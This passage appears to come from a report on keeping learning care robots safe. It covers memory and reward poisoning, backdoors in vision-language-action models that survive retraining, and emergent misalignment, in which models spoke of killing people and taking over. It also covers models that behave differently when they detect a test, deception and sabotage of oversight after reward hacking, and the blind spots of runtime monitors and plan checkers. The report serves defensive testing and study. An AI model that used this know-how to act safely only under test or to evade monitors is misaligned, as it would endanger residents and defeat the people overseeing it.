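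*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that attacks on the memories of two language-model agents succeeded about half the time on average. The agents retrieved stored entries without checking their source. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that a single planted observation could affect an agent's behaviour in later sessions, though the effect varied widely between memory systems. Both papers tested software agents. For such an attack to work on a robot, its planner would also have to turn the false memory into a feasible movement. Li and colleagues still list memory tampering among the threats to robots, because it can make unsafe behaviour recur.

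### The success signal

A few false labels can change which behaviour learning favours when safe and unsafe behaviour score almost the same. In the earlier example of dark shapes on the floor, where one shape in twenty was a person and injuries counted as failures, walking on would give 931 successes in 1,000 attempts and stopping would give 950. If somebody relabelled 20 of the injuries as successes, walking on would score 951 and learning would favour it over stopping.

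The margin depends on the situation. If one shape in five were a person, walking on would score 784, and reversing the preference would take 167 false labels. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives exact conditions, for a simplified class of learning problems, under which an attacker who can tamper only a limited amount can make a learner adopt a chosen policy. Some problems resist such attacks unless the attacker tampers heavily, even when the learner has no special defence. The paper also uses the theory to tell vulnerable problems from resistant ones in more complex simulated environments. It seems that no one has tested this on a physical robot.

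A robot with fixed weights could be vulnerable too. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) deals with systems that adapt to the rewards they receive during use without changing their weights. The robot arm in Shi and colleagues' plate experiment used its recorded rewards to choose between two plates. Anyone who could alter those rewards could probably have changed where the arm went.

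OpenAI's 2019 post *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences* describes a training signal that was completely reversed by accident. The company was training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that people would rate lowest. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the term that kept the model close to ordinary language, and the writing stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

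In the simplified decision rule, the same kind of error would make λ, the weight on harm, negative without any attacker.

The effect on a robot would depend on what its success signal measures. The two robot fleets described earlier recorded only whether the task succeeded. If their labels were reversed, training would reward failure, and a robot asked to fetch a glass of water could fail most easily by standing still. Reversing a signal that penalised injuries would be more dangerous, because training would reward injuries.

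### Why protective skill can serve harm

A robot that is good at avoiding injuries must estimate where people are and what would hurt them, and those estimates are just as useful for causing injuries.

Suppose the robot is helping the resident out of a chair and can hold them in two ways that take equally long. It estimates the expected injury h at 0.01 for a supporting hold and 0.5 for a hold that could pull them off balance. With λ at 20, the harm terms are 0.2 and 10, and the robot chooses the supporting hold because it has the lower total. With λ at −20, they are −0.2 and −10, so it chooses the dangerous one. A less skilled robot that put h at 0.25 for both holds would have no preference between them, whatever the sign of λ. The same knowledge of injury that makes the robot safer while λ is positive therefore makes it more dangerous if λ becomes negative.

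The same overlap appears in whole tasks. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each of their 270 harmful instructions as a harmless one, and both sets used the same 11 robot skills. For example, a robot that can move to a patient's bedside to help can also stand there to block the nurse.

The argument applies less directly to a VLA, which may have copied gentle movements from human demonstrators without learning to estimate injury. In that case, an attacker would have to retrain it with new examples, as in the backdoor experiments. A language-model planner is probably easier to redirect in this way because it has already learned a lot about what injures people.

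### Whether tampering can install a general harmful goal

The planner in *MuTRAP* learned to produce particular harmful plans that the researchers had chosen in advance. The experiment gives no reason to think that it would have looked for another way to hurt someone if the knife had been missing. A robot with a general harmful goal would look for one, and it would be harder to defend against because nobody could list its harmful actions beforehand.

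The main evidence that narrow tampering can have broader effects comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on harmful examples in one area starts to behave badly in others. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after training GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model's answers to unrelated questions then included statements that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world.

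The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, which suggests that the apparent motive mattered as well as the code. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that was broadly misaligned only when a cue was present, so a backdoor can hide a general tendency as well as a fixed action.

Later work has confirmed the effect but found it less common than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original headline rate of about 20% came from eight questions chosen because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it in both training runs. Those two were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters.

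The misalignment also appeared late in training, when the models had already learned 93% of the coding task on average, so a maker could often avoid it by stopping early. This helps a maker who has included bad data by mistake, but a deliberate attacker would have no reason to stop.

Researchers at Imperial College London found that training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports advice produced higher rates of misalignment than training them on insecure code, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models trained in the same three areas and found that between 26.8% and 34.5% of their answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. Most answers were not misaligned, which fits an unreliable bad tendency better than a goal the model pursues consistently.

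Altering the success signal can produce the same result. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports broad misalignment after reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice. Models that learned to exploit the scoring of real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often. The study also found that misalignment caused by training on insecure code could be easy to undo, since 200 harmless training examples fully suppressed it.

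The rate of misalignment a study finds depends partly on the method of measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. It also reports that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, whereas models trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations.

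The test closest to a robot used a model that interprets images but does not control movement. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give racist answers about photographs of faces, then asked it about unrelated everyday images. Its misalignment score rose from about 1 to 71 on a scale from 0 to 100. The trained model scored 41 on text questions alone, so a test without images would have understated the problem.

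Each score came from the worst of three answers, so the scores overstate how badly the model typically behaves. Still, the model was about the size of some current VLAs and far smaller than the two open models in which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect. The training data may explain the difference, because openly hateful answers are closer to general misconduct than insecure code is. Further training on harmless examples reduced the misalignment but did not remove it.

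Nobody seems to have published a test of emergent misalignment on a policy that moves a robot. The earlier evidence that many VLAs memorise routines is some reason to expect the effects of harmful training to spread less widely in them. The evidence of risk is stronger for language-model planners, because they are more like the models in these studies.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

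Later training removes some backdoors from robot models and leaves others almost intact. In Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, the researchers planted backdoors in VLAs and then retrained the models on clean data, as a robot maker would when adapting a model it had downloaded. They measured how well each backdoor still worked with the formula

attack success = (1 − success with cue ÷ normal success with cue) × (success without cue ÷ normal success without cue)

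where "normal" refers to a model without a backdoor, and the result is capped at 100%. In one group of simulated tasks, the retrained model succeeded 2.0% of the time with the cue and 95.6% without it. The normal model's figures were 96.2% and 96.9%. This gives (1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9), or about 97%. "Attack success" here means that the robot failed at its task only when the cue was present. It does not mean that anybody was, or could have been, hurt.

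After clean retraining, an older type of backdoor scored 31.7% across four groups of simulated tasks, while the type that Zhou and colleagues designed to persist scored 95.3%. On a physical arm, the scores were 36.6% and 79.8%. Zhou and colleagues were comparing their own method with a competitor's, so an independent test would be valuable. The Robot Report conflicts with their result, describing the older type as still effective after fine-tuning. Differences in the amount and kind of retraining may explain the disagreement.

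Retraining on clean data can fail to remove a backdoor because the data doesn't contain the cue, so none of the examples distinguish a policy with the backdoor from one without it. Similarly, training can leave a proxy goal in place when no example distinguishes it from the intended goal. A backdoor disappears only if other changes to the weights happen to disrupt it. Retraining changes some parts of a VLA hundreds of times more than others, so a backdoor in a part that barely changes is likely to survive.

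Learning on the job might likewise weaken the backdoor by accident or leave it intact, because months of ordinary nights in the care home would contain no examples of the cue. Zhou and colleagues assumed that the attacker altered the model before its release. Any maker that built on such a model could unknowingly pass the backdoor to its own fleet.

### From a demonstration to a lasting change of goal

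Most researchers in these studies gave themselves the access that an attacker would have to obtain. Al Nahian and colleagues started with control of the adaptation data or process, and Zhou and colleagues started with control of the model before release. Laflamme gained control of a commercially available humanoid from outside, but he did not change its learned goal.

An attacker who wanted a lasting change would also have to get the tampered model into use and keep it there. A routine update could overwrite altered weights, and signature checks can stop a robot from loading files its maker didn't approve. Tampering with the maker's training data avoids both problems, because the maker would sign the resulting model and send it to the whole fleet.

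Other parts of the robot can still stop a harmful plan. The policy may be unable to perform the movement, the motor layer may limit its force, and a separate check may reject the plan before it starts. The toy-hand demonstration showed that a robot could carry out such a plan with light objects in a laboratory. It did not test whether the robot could injure a person who moved away or resisted.

Showing that the robot's goal had changed would take more evidence. The robot would have to cause harm in situations the attacker had not prepared, try another method when the first failed, and keep doing so after updates. No published experiment seems to have shown all of this on a physical robot. Separate findings make such a change plausible in a robot with a capable language-model planner, though emergent misalignment is still too inconsistent for an attacker to rely on. An attacker who only wanted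 to injure one resident would not need a lasting change of goal, because brief control of the motors could be enough.

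## Testing each new version before the robot uses it

A maker can test every new version of the care robot in the same staged scenes and compare its behaviour with that of earlier versions. Because the scenes don't change, any difference comes from the robot or from chance, and enough trials can make chance an unlikely explanation.

A version here means everything that shapes the robot's behaviour, including its weights, stored memories and standing instructions. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot kept the same policy weights and learned only by revising notes in its memory. On a block-sorting task, it succeeded in 61% of 100 trials while it was learning, but in only 6% of later tests that started from its final notes. A maker who tested only after retraining the weights would have missed this decline.

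### Scenes that separate protection from its proxies

The most useful test scenes are distinguishing situations, where protecting people and pursuing a likely proxy goal call for different actions. Testers can list the proxy goals that would have earned full marks in training, then look for a change to the scene that would make a robot pursuing each one fail to protect people.

| Scene | Robot that protects the resident | Robot that keeps the resident seated | Robot that keeps the call alarm silent |
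|---|---|---|---|
| The resident tries to stand on a quiet night | Coaxes them back down | Coaxes them back down | Coaxes them back down |
| The same, but a fire alarm is sounding | Leads them out | Coaxes them back down | Coaxes them back down |
| The resident has fallen and is reaching for the call button | Calls a nurse | Lifts them into the chair | Moves the button away |

The fire exposes a wrong goal but doesn't identify it, while the fall separates all three robots.

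A robot could also fail these scenes because it can't perform the right movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* reduces this problem by testing models on new combinations of steps they have already learned. In one task, the models had learned to pack a burger and then fries, and a burger and then a drink. When told to pack fries and then a drink, they tended to reach for the burger. In the care home, testers should first check that the robot can lead somebody to the door when asked. If it can, but doesn't do so in the fire scene, inability is less likely to be the reason.

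The same study found that π0.5 often stalled when a familiar word and the picture implied opposite movements. The researchers suspect the two signals cancelled out. A robot that stalled in front of a resident would appear to be protecting them, so the test set also needs scenes where standing still does harm.

### One change at a time

Test results are easier to interpret when testers compare pairs of scenes that differ in only one factor. Suppose the robot is fetching water and a blanket lies in its path. Testers can put a dummy under the blanket or leave it out, replace the blanket with a coat, or add "hurry" to the instruction. If the robot stops whether or not the dummy is there, it may be protecting people, or it may just avoid blankets.

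Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO on this principle. It separately changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. OpenVLA and π0 always failed once the object had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4. Some models seemed to handle reworded instructions well, but that means little for models whose behavior barely changed when the instruction was nonsense.

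A test set needs both changes that should alter the robot's behaviour and changes that should not. For example, a robot that takes the same path whether or not a dummy is under a blanket fails the test.

Changing one factor at a time can miss a fault that appears only when two change together. The robot might stop for the dummy when it has plenty of time and avoid the empty blanket when it is in a hurry, yet walk over the dummy when it is in a hurry. Three factors with two settings each give only eight combinations, so testers can run them all. Ten factors give 1,024, so testers would have to choose which to run. They could sensibly start by pairing the presence of a person with each of the other factors.

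### Measuring more than task success

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked 24 policies against eight kinds of safety rule on two widely used sets of simulated tasks. The rules include limits of 200 newtons on contact force, roughly the weight of 20 kilograms, and 5 millimetres on the movement of nearby objects. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so the limit on tilting a carried object doesn't apply when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

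Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, but each broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. In the kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful runs broke a rule. A higher success rate didn't guarantee safer behaviour. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than OpenVLA-7B on the tabletop tasks but followed the rules in 72.0% of its runs, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B.

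These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres can count as a violation. They also leave out the danger that matters most in a care home, since the scenes contain no people. Fan and colleagues partly address the first problem by scoring how serious the worst violation in each run was. For contact force, the score is

severity = min(1, (peak force − 200) / 200)

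for forces above 200 newtons, and zero otherwise. A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1. A maker who tracked this score could notice that a robot's collisions were getting harder even if they weren't getting more frequent.

Testers would record how closely the care robot passes the dummy, how fast it moves nearby, how hard it makes contact and whether it calls for help. They could also repeat the earlier detour test on each version.

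Fan and colleagues also used their safety labels to train π0.5, which raised the share of its runs that followed the rules from 85.0% to 90.8% on one group of tasks. A maker who trains on test results needs new scenes for the next test, because the robot may have memorized the scenes instead of learning the rules. Zhou and colleagues point out a similar weakness in the original LIBERO benchmark, whose test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved slightly.

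### What ROBO-COP's update gate misses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed ROBO-COP, a system that decides for itself whether to adopt a retrained policy. Its planner chooses between a vision-language-action model (VLA) and scripted movements, and keeps notes on what works. The system saves successful pieces of its work as training examples, and a language model decides when there are enough to justify retraining.

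The new policy then gets a trial period of up to 25 attempts at the robot's task, with the old policy as a backup. ROBO-COP adopts the new policy only if its overall success rate is no more than 10 percentage points below the old policy's recent rate. Success rates on skills that earlier updates targeted may not fall by more than 10 points either. Finally, a language-model reviewer must confirm from the records that the new policy can perform the skills this update targeted.

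Checking updates seems to prevent some losses of skill. In simulation, the gate rejected five of twelve new policies. After the learning period, ROBO-COP succeeded in 73.8% of tests, compared with 64.8% for a system that never changed its policy and 65.8% for one that retrained on a fixed schedule and adopted every result. On three physical tasks, average success was 50.0% with ROBO-COP and 38.3% without policy updates, but the whole difference came from one task with 20 tests per system. On another task, ROBO-COP did not retrain, and when the researchers forced an update, success was 20% instead of 40%.

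None of the gate's conditions tests for harm to people. A new policy could pass if it moved cups more reliably but swung the robot's elbow through the space where a resident stands. Harmful movements can also get into the training data, because a video judge checks each saved movement using six frames and could miss a brief knock between frames.

Adding "waits for the resident" to the list of protected skills would not be enough. A decline in a skill can block adoption only if the new policy has used that skill at least five times during the trial, and the robot may seldom need its most important protective skills. Each update may also lower a skill by up to 10 points. ROBO-COP allows three training attempts per task, so a skill could in principle lose 30 points, and a robot that updated for years could lose more. Comparing each version with the original as well as with its predecessor would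 expose this decline.

The trial is also short. Suppose the old policy succeeds 70% of the time, so the new one needs 60%, or 15 successes in 25 attempts, to pass. A policy whose true success rate had fallen to 50% would still pass about one time in five. If the gate counted injuries, 25 attempts without one would show only that the injury rate was probably below 11%. With the 10 attempts used on the physical robot, that limit would be 26%.

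ROBO-COP's handling of memory could create another risk. After each decision to adopt or reject a policy, it marks as unverified any notes that advise against using the VLA, so that the planner will reconsider them. This is sensible when the note is about a failed grasp, but in the care home the planner could also end up reconsidering a warning not to let the policy steer past the resident's walking frame.

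Most importantly, the trial takes place during the robot's ordinary work, so in the care home the resident would be present. Before a trial like ROBO-COP's, a maker could run the protective scenes in simulation and with dummies, and reject any version that did worse, no matter how much its task success had improved.

### Benchmarks of physical safety

Several benchmarks test whether the models behind robots understand physical danger. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written scenes, 287 videos, and 164 images paired with a physical limit, such as the heaviest load a robot can lift. They generated the written scenes and videos from US hospital injury reports, and people supplied the correct answers.

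| What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify the likely injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Judge whether the risk was severe | 88.7% correct, average of the same models |
| Judge how an action would affect the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge the severity of the risk after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
| Point only to objects or places that respected the robot's limits | Broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

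The models were better at recognising a danger than at judging what to do about it. They also did worse on video than on text, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5. Smaller models generally scored lower, which matters because a robot often needs a small, fast model on board.

These scores date from September 2025, and newer models do better on related tests. Google DeepMind released a planner model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, in July 2026. According to its launch charts, ER 2 followed safety instructions 97.9% of the time, compared with 47.2% for ER 1.6, released in April. On a test of detecting people within a metre, the score rose from 51.1% to 93.0%. These are the developer's own measurements, copied in *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) by a writer for a company that sells customer-support software.

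If the figures are right, a safety score can change by about 50 percentage points from one version to the next. This change was an improvement, but it shows why a maker can't assume that a new version will be as safe as the last. The detection score also doesn't distinguish missed people from false alarms.

The newest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests planners that direct other models. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain. Google DeepMind put the results in a separate safety report, not in the launch announcement.

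Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and did not resume work until the area was clear, but they don't say how many times they tested this. In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the model's intended uses, Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare.

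A planner's good score doesn't show that the policy that moves the robot is safe. SafeVLA-Bench tests the robot's movements, but its scenes contain no people. ASIMOV-2.0 does include people, but it tests a model's answers instead of a robot's movements. A maker of care robots would therefore need to test the complete robot around realistic dummies.

### How many trials are enough

Even a long run without any harm leaves room for a fairly high risk. If the chance of harm in each trial is p, the chance of 300 independent trials without harm is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

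(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If the robot passes the resident twenty times a night and harms them on 1% of passes, it would harm them once every five nights on average. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without harm. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. 300 runs past the same dummy in the same corridor provide little evidence about how the robot behaves in other rooms.

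Comparing two versions also takes many trials. In the household experiment described earlier, memories of harmless tasks raised GPT-4o's rate of carrying out hazardous instructions from 21.2% to 29.0%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise at the 5% significance level, testers would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

trials of each version, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This gives 7.84 × (0.167 + 0.206) / 0.0061, or about 480. With 269 separate trials of each version, the number of tasks in that experiment, the chance of detecting the rise would be only about 55%.

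Testers can reduce the number of runs they need by running both versions on the same scenes and counting the scenes where the results differ. If 12% of scenes changed from safe to harmful and 4.2% changed the other way, about 210 pairs of runs would be enough. Measuring distances reduces the number further. Testers would need about 63 runs of each version to detect a fall in the average passing distance from 60 to 55 centimetres, assuming a standard deviation of 10 centimetres.

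A maker who releases an update every week and tests each at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. A stricter level would produce fewer but would require more trials or miss more real changes. Repeating the test with new scenes after an alarm is probably a better use of the robot's time.

Random testing is weakest against rare triggers. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one scene in 10,000, the chance that it appears in none of 1,000 random scenes is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Testers would need about 30,000 scenes for a 95% chance of including it at least once. They can stage a rare event they have thought of, such as a fire, but they can't stage a trigger that only the attacker knows.

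### From the test room to the care home

Simulation makes it practical to run tens of thousands of trials, but a simulated resident may not lean, grab or lose balance as a real one would. Simulation can still reveal real problems. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that the failures it found in simulation also occurred on physical robots, and Fan and colleagues found runs that completed the task but were unsafe in a small test with a real robot arm.

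A robot can score higher in reality than in simulation. In the figures Utomo collected, ER 2 scored 60.0% when it directed a real robot's policy and 42.9% when it directed a simulated one. Makers therefore can't assume that a robot will do somewhat worse in reality. It is safer to run some of the same scenes in both settings and check whether the versions rank in the same order. Testers can then use simulation to search for scenes in which the robot behaves badly, and stage the worst ones with a dummy.

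A language-model planner may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Later that year, Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to detecting tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Both findings concern software, but a robot's planner could detect a test from similar cues, such as simulated images or a dummy that doesn't breathe.

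Suppose the robot would harm the resident in 1% of real encounters but behaves safely whenever it recognises a test, which it does nine times out of ten. It would then cause harm in 0.1% of tests and have a 74% chance of getting through 300 tests without harm, compared with 5% if it never recognised a test. Training on staged scenes could teach the robot to be careful only in scenes that look staged, even if it had no intention to deceive.

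Testers can make it harder for the robot to recognise a test by building scenes from recordings of ordinary nights and placing dummies in its usual rooms without warning. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour at work. If it passes 80 centimetres from dummies but 50 from residents in otherwise similar conditions, the test results don't reliably show how it treats residents.

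## Monitoring the robot while it works

A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs while the robot works and can raise an alarm or stop the robot. Unlike a staged test, it is running when the robot meets a trigger known only to an attacker or a situation its makers never imagined. Some monitors check the planner's list of steps. Others examine the VLA's internal activity, compare its successive movement commands, or track the robot's behavior over many nights.

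### Checking the plan before the robot moves

If a robot's planner writes out its steps, a monitor can check them before the robot moves. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, built a plan checker in response to attacks such as the backdoor behind the toy-hand demonstration. The checker first takes a description of the room and removes every object the plan doesn't involve. A language model then judges one action at a time, given the current state of the remaining objects and the actions so far. If it judges the action harmless, a second call to a language model works out how the action changes the room, and the checker stores the result for the next step. If it judges the action malicious, the robot stops.

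The memory is there because a combination of steps can cause harm. In one of the paper's examples, a robot pours detergent into a drinking glass and later empties the glass into a coffee maker. A care robot could fill a jug with cleaning fluid and, ten harmless steps later, use the same jug to serve the resident water.

To test the checker, Altaweel and colleagues inserted harmful sequences into 750 ordinary household plans. In the hardest cases, five or more harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method that shows the language model the whole plan at once. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans the checker flagged.

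| Language model | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

PROTEA made these three models worse, mainly because they became overcautious when they saw one action at a time. For example, they flagged a robot for walking towards a bin before it had thrown anything away. Three other models had missed far more when they read the whole plan (Phi-4's recall was only 50.7%), and PROTEA improved their recall substantially. A maker would therefore have to choose the method to suit the model.

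The harmful sequences covered fire, electricity, damaged property, lost items, contamination and harm to animals, but not pushing or trapping a person. In the demonstration on a physical robot, a harmful plan ran until a medicine container was in the bin, so the demonstration illustrates the danger better than it illustrates the defence.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, used formal logic in a system called RoboGuard. The maker supplies general rules such as "do not physically harm anyone". While the robot works, a language model reads those rules together with a map of nearby objects and places, and writes specific constraints for that scene. Two of the paper's examples are

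G(¬goto(person_1))

G(goto(doorway_1) → F(¬goto(doorway_1)))

where G means "at all times", F means "at some later time" and ¬ means "not". The first forbids the robot to drive to the person. The second lets it enter the doorway only if it later leaves, so that it can't block the exit. An ordinary program then checks the planner's steps against the constraints and rejects any plan that breaks one. The language model that writes the constraints never receives the user's request, which makes it harder for a user to talk it out of the rules.

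In simulation, attackers' prompts got the unguarded robot to carry out unsafe plans 92.3% of the time. With RoboGuard, they succeeded 2.3% of the time, or 5.2% when the attackers had full knowledge of the guard's internal state. In a test with 35 harmful requests on a physical wheeled robot, the unguarded planner complied with every attack prompt and the guarded one with none. RoboGuard blocked no safe tasks in either setting.

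RoboGuard can protect only what is on its map. In one trial, the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint until the robot's sensors detected somebody. If the care robot mistakes a resident on the floor for laundry, no constraint will protect them. A care robot also has to approach people to do its job, so instead of a rule against approaching them, it would need rules about how fast and how firmly to approach. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of logic may not suit systems whose safety depends on continuous motion.

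Both checkers examine named steps such as "walk to the bed", so neither can detect that the robot's elbow will hit the resident on the way. A robot that sends a short command straight to a VLA has no written plan for them to check.

### Detecting that a task is going wrong

Failure detectors monitor the VLA itself. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that uses the activity in the VLA's last layer to produce a failure score at each moment. The researchers had noticed that activity during failures looked similar even when the tasks differed, so they trained the network on successful and failed runs of several tasks.

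A method called conformal prediction uses a set of successful runs to set the alarm threshold so that no more than a chosen share of new successful runs, say 5%, should cross it. This guarantee assumes that the new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Learning on the job can break that assumption, because an update to the weights may change the activity that the detector measures. The maker would therefore need to recalibrate the detector after each update.

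On simulated tasks it had not been trained on, the better version of SAFE gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It added less than a millisecond to each of the VLA's computations.

SAFE's training labels mark every moment of a failed run as a failure, although the robot may have worked normally until the last few seconds. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*. They looked for the point where the failure score rises most sharply and trained the detector to give higher scores after that point than before it. They report that balanced accuracy, which weights failed and successful runs equally, was up to 11.7% higher than with the best earlier detector of this type.

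Collecting failures near people is dangerous, and some detectors don't need them. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combined two such checks. One measures how far the VLA's internal activity is from the activity that its training data produced:

distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the current activity, μ is the average activity in the training data, and Σ describes how the training activity varies. A deviation counts more in a direction where the training activity varies little.

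The other check compares successive plans. Many VLAs plan further ahead than the robot moves before the next plan arrives, so two successive plans cover some of the same moments. Large, persistent differences between them suggest that the robot is failing. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either measure crosses its threshold. The second check wouldn't work on the sixteen-robot fleet described earlier, because those robots carried out each plan in full, so successive plans didn't overlap.

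Seligmann and colleagues tested both checks on six physical tasks with two VLAs. Their score summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds and has a maximum of 1. VLA-FAIL scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with X-VLA, but between 0.63 and 0.96 with π0.5. Computation took only 1 to 3 milliseconds per plan.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, tried to read from π0.5's internal activity how much of the task remained. They used a probe, a simple model trained to read one piece of information from a network's activity, and needed only successful demonstrations to train it. Their monitor calculates

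score = estimated share of task remaining − (1 − t / T)

where t is the time since the start and T is the average length of a successful run. If fetching water usually takes 100 seconds, half the task should remain after 50 seconds. A probe reading of 0.7 at that point gives a score of 0.2, which means that the robot is behind schedule.

In simulation, this monitor scored a failed run above a successful one about 91% of the time. But with the threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, it had caught no failures a quarter of the way through the task, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. On a physical arm, it had trouble detecting spilled coffee beans, probably because they took up little of the image. A light knock to a resident's arm could be just as hard to detect.

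### Why a competent robot may raise no alarm

These detectors check for signs that a robot is struggling, so they may miss a robot that competently pursues a wrong goal and may flag one that is only being careful.

Suppose the resident steps into the corridor while the robot is fetching water. A robot that waits for them to pass still has 0.7 of the task left after 50 seconds, while one that squeezes past has only 0.4 left. The progress monitor scores them 0.2 and −0.1. With an alarm threshold of 0.15, it would flag the robot that waited but not the one that squeezed past, because Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately don't penalise a robot for being ahead of schedule. That choice is sensible for detecting failed tasks, which was their aim.

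SAFE has a similar limitation, since its labels record whether the task succeeded. VLA-FAIL's distance check may also miss a wrong goal learned in training, because pursuing that goal produces familiar activity. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss a robot that confidently ignores its instruction, and warn against relying on it alone around people.

*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) examined runs with a similar failure, in which a VLA carried out a goal that its instruction had forbidden. A detector based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next action, flagged only 21% of these runs. Reading the goal from the model's internal activity did no better than checking the instruction for the word "not".

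The result supports the worry that detectors may not raise an alarm, though the robot in that study had disregarded a prohibition rather than acquired a harmful goal. Nobody seems to have tested these detectors on a robot that works smoothly while putting a person at risk.

A monitor can do better if it has a description of what the robot should be doing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which uses separate checks for two kinds of failure. One detects erratic behaviour from changes in the policy's actions over time. The other uses a vision-language model to check whether the actions are advancing the task, which can catch a robot that steadily does something useless. A care robot's maker could add a check on the protective objective, such as whether the robot is keeping someone from leaving the room. This would work only if the model recognised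 the danger, and Sentinel's designers note that it detects failures as they happen and doesn't predict them.

### Robots that ask for help

Another approach is to let the robot ask a person for help when a situation is unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin. It compared several rules for when the agent should hand control to a supervisor, and the agent performed better with help under all of them.

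But the rules based on the agent's internal state triggered a request for help only after the agent had made a mistake. Trinh and colleagues found evidence that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all, so moving the coin didn't register as unfamiliar. In the care home, a robot that had learned to keep the resident seated might have no internal representation of whether the resident was in danger. If so, a fire wouldn't prompt it to call a nurse as long as the resident stayed in the armchair.

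Later work has focused on getting robots to ask for help when it is useful. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trained a mobile robot to decide when to ask, using records of how useful past interventions had been and how well the robot had progressed alone. In simulation and in a study with people and a physical robot, this reduced unnecessary requests and made exploration more efficient. It also helped novice supervisors without making experts perform worse.

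Such training makes sense for a robot that gets stuck, but it does little for one that is succeeding at the wrong goal, since it is making progress and past records would suggest that it needs no help. It would be safer to require the robot to call for help in certain situations, such as when a smoke alarm sounds or a floor sensor detects a fall, using a rule that its learning can't change.

### Inferring the goal from actions

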